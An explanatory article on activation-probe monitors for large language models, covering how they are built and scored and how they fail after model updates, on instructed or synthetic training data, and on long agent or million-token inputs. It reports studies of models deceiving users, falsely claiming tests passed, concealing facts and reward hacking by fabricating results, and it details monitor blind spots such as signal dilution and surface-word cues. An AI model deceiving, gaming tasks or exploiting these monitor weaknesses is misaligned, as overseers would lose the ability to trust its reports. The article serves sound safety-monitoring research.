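# How activation monitors fail after model updates, fine-tuning and training on off-policy data

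## What an activation monitor is and what it depends on

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state as the model runs. It raises an alarm when that state suggests something the monitor's developers want to catch, such as a request for help with a weapon or a reply that deceives the user. By late 2026 the developers of the largest commercial models were using such monitors, mostly against misuse in biology and computer security. The monitors take very little compute to run, and on published tests the better ones perform nearly as well as alternatives that need far more.

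An activation monitor also depends on the specific model version and set of examples that developers used to fit it. If the developer later retrains the model, or users start sending it inputs a hundred times longer, the monitor still returns a score for every input, but nobody can tell from the logs whether the scores still mean what they used to. Silent decay is a loss of accuracy that produces no error message and can be detected only by measuring accuracy again.

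### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token in its input, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector has to contain whatever the model needs to predict the next token. In earlier layers, it also carries a lot of other information, such as what language the text is in or what the user seems to want.

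An activation is this vector at one layer for one token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which it lists as having 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. By those figures, a thousand-token prompt produces 46,000 activations, or about 188 million numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight of its own, sums the products and adds a constant:

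score = w·h + b

Suppose activations had only three numbers. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any score to a number between 0 and 1 that can be read like a probability, in this case 0.73. The vector w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation points along it. The method works to the extent that the model represents the property along a consistent direction, which isn't guaranteed.

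### Building a monitor

A monitor consists of a probe, a rule for combining the scores of many tokens, and a threshold. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a typical procedure to build several monitors for catching requests for help with biological weapons.

They started with about 70,000 labelled prompts, half of them attempts to get weapons information and half harmless. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts, following a document that set out permitted and restricted content. Automatic transformations then turned many of them into other languages, ciphers and jailbreaks (wordings designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

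The builder then runs each example through the model and saves the activations, which leaves the model unchanged. The builder also chooses which layers to save. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), uses a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, their all-layer probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

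Fitting the probe means finding good values for w and b, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the sigmoid of the score is near 1 on the harmful examples and near 0 on the harmless ones. When the probe gives a harmful example probability p, the penalty is −ln p. This penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so the procedure puts the most weight on correcting confident mistakes.

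Training labels usually apply to whole conversations, whereas a probe reads activations at individual tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average the activations over each prompt and fit the probe to the averages. That suits a filter that classifies a prompt after processing all of it, but a monitor that has to interrupt a reply halfway through needs a sensible score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and one then gives a recipe for a nerve agent. If each token is given the label of its conversation, the shared opening is labelled harmful once and harmless once, so its fitted probability of being harmful settles at 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues address this by weighting each token's penalty by the exponential of its score, so that low-scoring tokens hardly count, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.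 They also average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during fitting, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged. The rate of successful attacks was lowest with both measures and highest with neither.

The monitor must reduce many token scores to one. A plain mean can hide a short run of high scores, since ten tokens scoring 1 in a thousand-token prompt that otherwise scores 0 produce a mean of 0.01. An exponential moving average instead keeps a running value, made up of half the current token's score and half the previous running value, and the monitor reports its peak. An isolated token scoring 1 raises the running value to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875, however long the rest of the text is. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the probe with the plain mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. With the moving average, essentially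 the same probe performed between two classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

The last component is the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Setting it requires deciding which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead accepted more false alarms to catch more harm. It did this by widening its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway.

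### Measuring a monitor

The two basic measures come from a table of counts. Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold has scored 10,100 conversations for which the true answers are known:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that set off the alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. More than half of the 190 alarms are false, even though both rates look good, because harmless conversations far outnumber true cases.

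Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the threshold. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

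A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. If 1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 99% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.99. But a developer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1% must set the threshold above all the harmful prompts, which makes recall zero. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore compute a variant of AUROC on a logarithmic scale, restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Much of the research on how monitors fail reports ordinary AUROC, so a small reported drop may accompany a large drop in recall at the threshold a developer uses.

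### Why developers use them, and which ones do

The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, because it reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway. The alternative is a second language model that reads and judges every conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing bill. In the Gemma example, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of six orders of magnitude for probes that performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. The saving depends on the alternative, but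 on any of these estimates the probe adds almost no computation. It is also quick, since its score for a token is ready as soon as the model has processed that token.

Probes can also be combined with separate classifiers, which need more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that averaging the probe's score with a classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone. On its own, the probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Their production system therefore works in two stages. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). In December 2025 they ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment,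 a trial in which a new system scores real conversations but does not yet control them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of running a single large classifier on all traffic. In about 1,700 hours of paid attempts to break it, attackers found one serious vulnerability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows that the same design is still used for computer security in Fable 5.1, the generally available version. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks cyber-related, and a trained language model then decides, taking the probe's result into account. At Google, the experiments by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that now detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6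 System Card* (2026), from July, lists newly added activation classifiers on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, where they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the safeguards for the company's next model as an extension of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, though it does not list activation classifiers for Astra.

Companies other than the model developers have also started using activation monitors. The Japanese internet company Rakuten runs probes that it built with the interpretability company Goodfire to detect personal data. The probes read the activations of a "sidecar", a separate model that runs alongside the main one. They scored 96% on the task, while asking the same model for its answer directly scored 51%.

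### What has to stay the same

All of the figures above describe how a monitor performed under the conditions its builders tested. They apply to later use only if the model and the kind of input have not changed, and if the training examples resembled the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

A probe depends on the model because the weights in w refer to particular positions in the activation, and further training can change what those positions contain. If an update swapped the first two numbers in the three-number example, the model would express the same content as (−1, 2, 0.5). The unchanged probe would then return −2 instead of 1, and the probability would fall from 0.73 to 0.12. Real updates are seldom this simple, and how far they move activations has to be measured. A frozen probe is fitted on one model version and applied unchanged to a later one, while a refitted probe is trained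 again on the current version's activations. Realignment is an intermediate option that keeps the frozen probe and maps the new activations back towards the old ones.

A model can be updated in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA trains about 131,000. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. It involves no training, but the rounding slightly changes every activation. A sidecar like Rakuten's avoids the problem as long as nobody updates the sidecar, but it requires running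 a second model.

Inputs can change even when the model stays the same. A developer may train a probe on single short questions and then deploy it on an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, as it works through a million tokens of code. Kramár and colleagues found that probes that did well on short prompts could fail on long ones. Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long agent tasks because it believes these are what make large-scale abuse possible.

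The requirement on training examples is the hardest to check, especially when the monitor targets something the model does rather than something a user asks for. Suppose the monitor should catch a coding agent that says tests passed when it never ran them. An on-policy example is text that the monitored model produced in the situation under study, without anyone telling it to misbehave. Here, that means a real session in which the agent made the false report. Such sessions may be rare, and someone has to find them. An instructed example is text that the model produced because a prompt told it to show the behaviour, such as an order to lie about the tests. An off-policy example is text that a person, another model or an earlier version of the model wrote, and that the developer feeds through the monitored model to collect activations.

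All three can contain the same false sentence, but the model's activations on it may differ. If the model was told to lie, the activations also encode that instruction, and a probe can score perfectly on its training set by detecting the instruction. If the transcript is borrowed, the model is processing a deception it did not choose. The distinction matters less for prompts, because a user's words are never the model's own. This is partly why misuse monitors could rely so heavily on synthetic data.

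## Choosing training examples: synthetic, instructed or the model's own behaviour

The ideal training set for a monitor of model behaviour would contain a few thousand on-policy examples of the misbehaviour and as many similar sessions without it. Builders almost never have such a set because the misbehaviour is usually rare.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had nine recent models carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. Each task included something, such as a corrupted file or a threatening notice, that gave the model a reason to misreport what it had done. A judge model reached a clear verdict on 4,080 runs and called 424 of them (10%) deceptive. It could assign a type to 414 of these: 343 false claims, 69 cases of concealment, and 2 of equivocation, meaning evasive wording about a problem the model had noticed. Claude Opus 5 produced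 no deceptive runs in 472, so someone building a monitor for that model would have had no positive examples. The tasks were designed to provoke deception, so ordinary use presumably yields less.

Natural examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in a task's grading instead of doing the task, are also scarce. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, reports that agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and that their hacks were of only a few types, such as fabricating results or picking favourable random seeds. The researchers had 41 natural cases after automatic screening and a human check.

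Deliberately training a model to hack does not reliably fix the shortage either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The training produced hacking less readily than the team expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another.

### Substitutes for the real thing

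Builders therefore train on something else. The table lists the usual substitutes, roughly from nearest to furthest from real misbehaviour.

| Kind of example | Who writes the text | What a probe may detect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | The monitored model, in an invented scenario that rewards misbehaviour | Features of the scenarios |
| Trained | A copy of the model, after training that taught it to misbehave | Differences between the copy and the original |
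| Instructed | The monitored model, under orders to misbehave | The order |
| Edited | An agent in a real session, with misbehaviour inserted afterwards | The style of the inserted text |
| Borrowed | Another model, in real sessions | The other model's style |
| Synthetic | A person or another model, from a description of the behaviour | Style, phrasing and trigger words |

Examples from scenarios that tempt the model into the behaviour still count as on-policy if the scenarios resemble the situations where the monitor will be used. The order is only a rough guide, since carefully made synthetic data may well work better than examples from a badly built scenario.

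*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) draws answers from an original model and from three copies that reinforcement learning had taught to exploit loopholes. On the coding tasks, each copy answered 704 held-out problems five times, giving 10,560 answers in total, and an automatic check labelled every one. This method supplies enough examples, but if most of the hacks in such a set come from the copies and most of the clean answers from the original, a probe can score well by detecting which model wrote each answer. The set therefore needs clean answers from the copies too.

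*Aligning Autoresearch* created edited examples by inserting hacks into agent transcripts, then had two other models check that the later output was consistent with the insertion. This added 128 synthetic cases to the 41 natural ones. Insertion gives exact labels because the builder knows which command is the hack and where it is, but the agent never decided to run that command.

### Instructed against spontaneous deception

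Instructing a model to deceive is the easiest way to get examples of deception in its own words. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. McKenzie and colleagues cite the results as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets.

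Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran the comparison in both directions on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, each of which puts a fact in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and then has a user ask about it. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt also tells Llama to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In one, Llama operates delivery vehicles and must lie about whether a vehicle needed remote help. The spontaneous scenarios give Llama a motive to deceive but don't tell it to. In one, Llama compiles a factory's safety logs and knows that a failed guard injured a worker and that reporting it will bring heavy fines.

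A judge model, GPT-4.1 Mini, labelled the spontaneous replies as honest or deceptive. Each instructed reply took its label from its instruction, so the instruction alone was enough to predict the label.

Luikham fitted logistic-regression probes and got the best results at layer 35. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the probe's accuracy on deceptive replies and its accuracy on honest replies.

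| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The drop from 0.981 to 0.918 means that the share of deceptive–honest pairs the probe ranks the wrong way round rises from 1.9% to 8.2%. Averaged over three runs, the probe trained on instructed deception missed 18% of spontaneous deceptions, while the one trained on spontaneous deception missed 9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4% of honest replies.

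Even 0.918 is optimistic, because it comes from the best combination of layer and token position, and finding that combination required spontaneous examples. In the run that Luikham reports layer by layer, the probe trained on instructed examples had a balanced accuracy on spontaneous deception of 50% (chance) at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30 and 87% at layer 35. On instructed deception, probes reading the reply scored 100% at all four layers, so a builder with only instructed examples would have had no reason to prefer layer 35 to layer 20.

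Transfer was even worse when the probes had to classify the type of deception. With three labels (fabrication, omission and honest), the probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, where random guessing would get 33%. The probe trained on spontaneous examples identified 93% and 77%. But the probe trained on instructed examples also labelled 99.5% of honest replies correctly, so testing it only on honest replies would have missed the problem.

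Luikham also measured how similar the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception are. Each direction is the average activation on deceptive replies minus the average on honest ones. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Over the tokens of the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for chance. The directions clearly share a component, but it is the smaller part of each. For fabrication, it accounts for about 27% (0.519²) of each direction's squared length.

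Probes transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones, or that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. Another possible explanation is that instructed examples contain both a lie and an order to lie. A probe trained on them can rely on the order, which is missing in real use, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies would still detect the lie in instructed examples. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

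Probe performance also depends on token position. At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, even a probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of only 0.604. Almost all of the signal that probes could detect appeared once the model was writing. Oddly, the probe trained on instructed deception transferred best when Luikham fitted it at that last prompt token and applied it to the reply.

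The last prompt token also gave the best directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The instructed fabrication direction from this position raised the judge's average fabrication score on spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. A direction that strongly controls a behaviour may therefore still detect it poorly, so detection needs to be measured separately from steering.

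These results come from one model and from generated scenarios whose realism nobody has confirmed. The labels are also imperfect, since the judge agreed with Luikham's hand ratings of 120 replies 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The same judge labelled both the training and the test examples for the spontaneous probe, so part of that probe's lead could come from matching the judge's labelling habits. That could hardly explain the failure to recognise fabrications, though, where the gap is about 76 percentage points.

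### Trigger words and another writer's style

Prompts written by people or other models don't tell the model to lie, but they can contain other cues that reveal their label. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each training set combined one public collection of harmful prompts with one collection of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

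The researchers then gave the same task to naive Bayes, a classifier that uses no language model and only counts words or short runs of words. It compares how common each word is in the two classes and adds up the logarithms of the ratios. If "how" is three times as common in the harmful class, each "how" adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to a prompt's harmfulness score. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so a probe's near-perfect score on such data is no evidence that it detects harmfulness.

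The probes performed much worse on unfamiliar collections. Those trained on one harmful collection, BeaverTailsEval, flagged only 11% to 31% of the harmful prompts in another, HarmBench. Those trained on a third, ForbiddenQuestions, flagged at most 8%. A threshold set on one dataset often doesn't suit another, which may explain part of this. But one Gemma 3 27B probe flagged none of HarmBench and 10% of Dolly, a harmless collection, so it scored some harmless prompts higher than every HarmBench prompt.

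Wang and colleagues tested what the probes were detecting by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. Individual words also triggered false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

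Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-matching is inherent to probing, since they got similar results with other layers, other types of classifier, and models that had not yet had instruction training. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because none of those variations changed the training sets, in which every harmful prompt came from one collection and every harmless prompt from another. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, scored 94% to 98% on familiar collections. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. The relevant information was therefore somewhere in the model, but a probe could fit this training data well without it.

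### Synthetic examples that carried over

The best evidence for synthetic data comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. When the researchers asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages directly, the messages relied on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write requests for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous cases, trained a word-count classifier on the data, and removed examples where words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

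Their six test sets included medical records, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Five contained natural text, and the sixth contained synthetic tool-use conversations. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 without training on any examples from these sets. The shift between their training and test data was much larger than the one that caused Wang and colleagues' probes to fail.

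At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score better by reproducing GPT-4o's judgements of what is high-stakes. However, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78%). The filter also missed some trigger words. A message about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit counted as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

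In a summary of the research, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled real examples from the target datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Probes trained first on synthetic examples and then on real ones did better than probes trained on the real ones alone.

Studies of reward hacking also report some transfer from training data to new settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that simple probes, built from the difference between average activations, easily detect reward hacking. Steering methods developed on coding agents also reduced hacking in natural-language tasks. This is evidence about control, however, and Luikham's results suggest that control and detection should not be treated as the same thing. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues study detection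 in *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations* (2026).

*Breaking Bad* (2026) moves further from real behaviour by building its direction from generated stories about tasks that are going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, activations rose along this direction in the turns before an agent first cheated on an impossible coding task. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. A direction taken from fiction can therefore help predict cheating, but not accurately enough to use as an alarm. The result did not hold in GPT-OSS-20B, where the equivalent direction identified failing runs but could not distinguish those that would end in cheating from honest failures.

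### Why some substitutes work

One possible explanation is that substitutes for the model's own behaviour work when the text alone shows what the monitor should detect. A message about a patient who has stopped breathing is high-stakes whoever wrote it, and the model has to process it in much the same way. Whether a statement is deceptive, however, depends on what the speaker knows, so it matters more whether the monitored model chose the words.

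If the target is visible in the text, though, a monitor may not need activations. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a test on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which learned to exploit a planted bug in the grading of arithmetic problems. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output such as string matching. The model learned only crude hacks, so the test doesn't show whether probes would do better on subtle ones. The result still suggests that substitute data are safest for targets where a probe's main advantage over reading the text is that it takes less compute.

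Visibility cannot fully explain these failures. Luikham's scenarios state the true fact in the prompt, so a fabricated reply openly contradicts it, yet the probe trained on instructed examples still missed most fabrications. In each failure, the training set contained a feature that correlated with the label and was easier to detect than the target behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' data this was the phrasing of each collection, and in Luikham's it was the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues looked for such features and removed many of them.

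This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tests it directly by training probes for the same target on the same model, with and without the giveaway. The contrast is also less sharp than it looks from the headline figures. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which falls when scores shift, while McKenzie and colleagues mostly report AUROC, which is unaffected by such shifts.

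### Mixing real and synthetic examples

Builders can also use real examples where they have them and fill the gaps with synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for the agents in AgentDecept. They had plenty of real examples of false claims but few of concealment and hardly any of equivocation, so they wrote 12 scenario templates and had Gemini 3.8 Flash produce paired deceptive and honest dialogues from them, with simulated tool output.

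They then ran the real and synthetic transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted one probe for each type of deception to its layer 27 activations. All of the examples are therefore off-policy for GLM-4.7-Flash, which is processing a record of another agent's behaviour, including the tool output that contradicts the agent's report. The method can audit models whose activations are inaccessible, but it provides little evidence about whether a model's activations reveal its own deception.

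The researchers tested the probes on real Gemini transcripts. They set the false-positive rate per harmless turn, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of many turns is higher than that rate.

| | False-claim probe | All three probes together |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive / other transcripts | 37 / 295 | 39 / 293 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 19% | 18% |
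| Recall at 2% | 57% | 36% |
| Recall at 5% | 100% | 74% |

The false-claim probe ranks transcripts very well, but at a strict threshold it misses four deceptions in five. The results don't show whether the synthetic examples helped. Zhang and colleagues added them to cover concealment and equivocation, but the combined test has only two more deceptive transcripts than the test for false claims. At a 5% false-positive rate, the false-claim probe alone caught all 37 of its cases, while the three probes together caught 29 of 39, probably because the 5% limit applies to their combined false alarms, so each probe needs a higher threshold. Finding out whether the synthetic examples helped would require a comparison with probes trained only on the real transcripts, or a test set with more concealment.

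### Choices open to a builder

A builder who has to train on substitutes can still test on real behaviour, and a test set can be far smaller than a training set. In the AgentDecept results, the false-claim probe caught 21 of 37 cases at the 2% setting, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval for recall of about 41% to 71%. That is too wide to choose between two good probes, but narrow enough to identify a poor one that catches only 16% of fabrications. Harmless sessions are plentiful, so the builder can measure the false-positive rate much more precisely.

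Some on-policy examples should be used to choose the layer and token position, since Luikham's instructed data could not guide that choice. The final measurement needs different examples. Variants of one task should stay on the same side of the split, because a probe trained on one variant may classify another by its subject. AgentDecept, for instance, has 477 variants of only 257 tasks. Any remaining real examples can be used for training, since McKenzie and colleagues got a clear gain from training on 32.

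When on-policy cases are too rare even for a test set, the nearest replacement is scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, like Luikham's. Builders can also make the harmless examples as similar as possible to the harmful ones. For instructed data, that means including sessions where the model was ordered to lie but told the truth, and labelling each session by the model's reply. A probe that detects only the order will then get those sessions wrong during training.

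The builder can add a text-only baseline with little extra work, by training a word-count classifier on the same examples as the probe and scoring it on the same test sets. If the classifier matches the probe on held-out training data, that test is too easy to show what the probe has learned. The comparison on real examples is more informative, because a probe that beats the classifier there is using something that word counts miss. Word counts are a weak baseline, so to find out whether activations add anything to the text, the builder also needs to compare the probe with a language model that reads the transcript, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

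Training and test scores should also come from the tokens that the deployed monitor will read. For spontaneous deception, Luikham's results suggest using the reply, where probes trained on real cases did best. Restricting a probe to the reply does not hide an instruction in the prompt, because activations in the reply also draw on earlier tokens. A builder can remove this cue by deleting the instruction before running the transcript through the model again. However, the model is then processing a lie it might never have told without the instruction, which makes the example closer to off-policy data. The on-policy test set can show whether removing the cue is worth this drawback for a particular model.

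## Testing the monitor on long inputs and agent sessions

Builders mostly train probes on short texts, which are cheaper to write, label and store, but inputs in deployment can be far longer. Length by itself affects the calculation that combines many token scores into one. Agent sessions also change the content, because much of the text comes from tools and misbehaviour may occur at any step. Researchers have tested length mostly by padding short requests with code, up to about a million tokens. The agent sessions they have tested are far shorter, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

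### Why a signal gets lost in a long prompt

Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of +5 and every other token −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the mean is above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = +0.2, which triggers the alarm. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same 20 tokens, the mean falls to (100 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.99, and the monitor misses them. A lower threshold for long prompts would hardly help. A harmless prompt averages −1 in this example, so the harmful tokens raise the mean by only 0.012, and real harmless prompts probably differ from one another by more than that.

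Combining token scores is called pooling. The table applies five pooling rules to the example, assuming the 20 harmful tokens are adjacent. Here sⱼ is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole input | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | +0.2 | −0.99 |
| Exponential average | highest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
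| Attention | Σⱼ aⱼ·sⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ) | +4.6 | −0.4 |
| Maximum | highest sⱼ | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Rolling window | highest mₜ, where mₜ = Σ aⱼ·sⱼ / Σ aⱼ over the w tokens ending at token t | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Kramár and colleagues compared versions of all five, with α = 0.5 and w = 10. In their attention, maximum and rolling-window probes, a small neural network transforms each token's activation into a shorter vector yⱼ. The token's score is then v·yⱼ, and training sets v and the vector q, which determines how much weight the token gets. These probes usually have 10 or 20 "heads", each with its own vectors, and add up the heads' results.

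Attention doesn't solve the problem, even though the probe learns which tokens matter, because the weights must add up to 1. The table assumes that a harmful token gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens then get 93% of the total weight in the short prompt, but only 10% in the long prompt, which has 9,980 harmless tokens.

Another option, described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), is to score only the last token. This also avoids dilution, but it relies on the model carrying the relevant information forward to that token.

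Taking the maximum token score fixes dilution but makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A 100-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 10,000-token prompt has about a 10% chance. A 900,000-token prompt would contain nine such tokens on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^900,000, or 99.99%. To keep false alarms to 1% of prompts that long, the chance per token would have to be about one in 90 million. This calculation treats tokens as independent. High scores tend to cluster in real text, so the true chance of a false alarm is lower, but it still rises with length.

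A rolling window reduces the effect of a single stray token while still picking up a sustained run of harmful ones. With equal weights, a stray token scoring +5 among tokens scoring −1 gives a ten-token window a mean of only −0.4, while a run of ten harmful tokens still gives +5. The exponential average damps stray tokens less, since the same token lifts the running value to +2. Learned weights can remove the window's protection if they are also high for the stray token, so whether the window works has to be measured.

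### Million-token prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measured this trade-off with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set they list was small, and almost all of its examples were short. It contained 1,928 attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attack conversations with several turns.

The researchers built the long tests by surrounding short requests with public code repositories on related subjects, nearly filling the model's million-token limit. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They discarded long attacks whose underlying request also appeared in the short training data, which left 436 of the 2,147 attacks.

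They compared classifiers by a weighted error over the test sets, Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. They used the same formula to set each probe's threshold, but only on short validation prompts. The results on long inputs therefore show how a monitor performs when it is tuned on short inputs and deployed on long ones.

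| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attack conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, exponential average | 1.7% | 14% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Maximum probe, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% | 3.3% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 0% | 82% | 21% | 9.8% |
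| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 4.9% |
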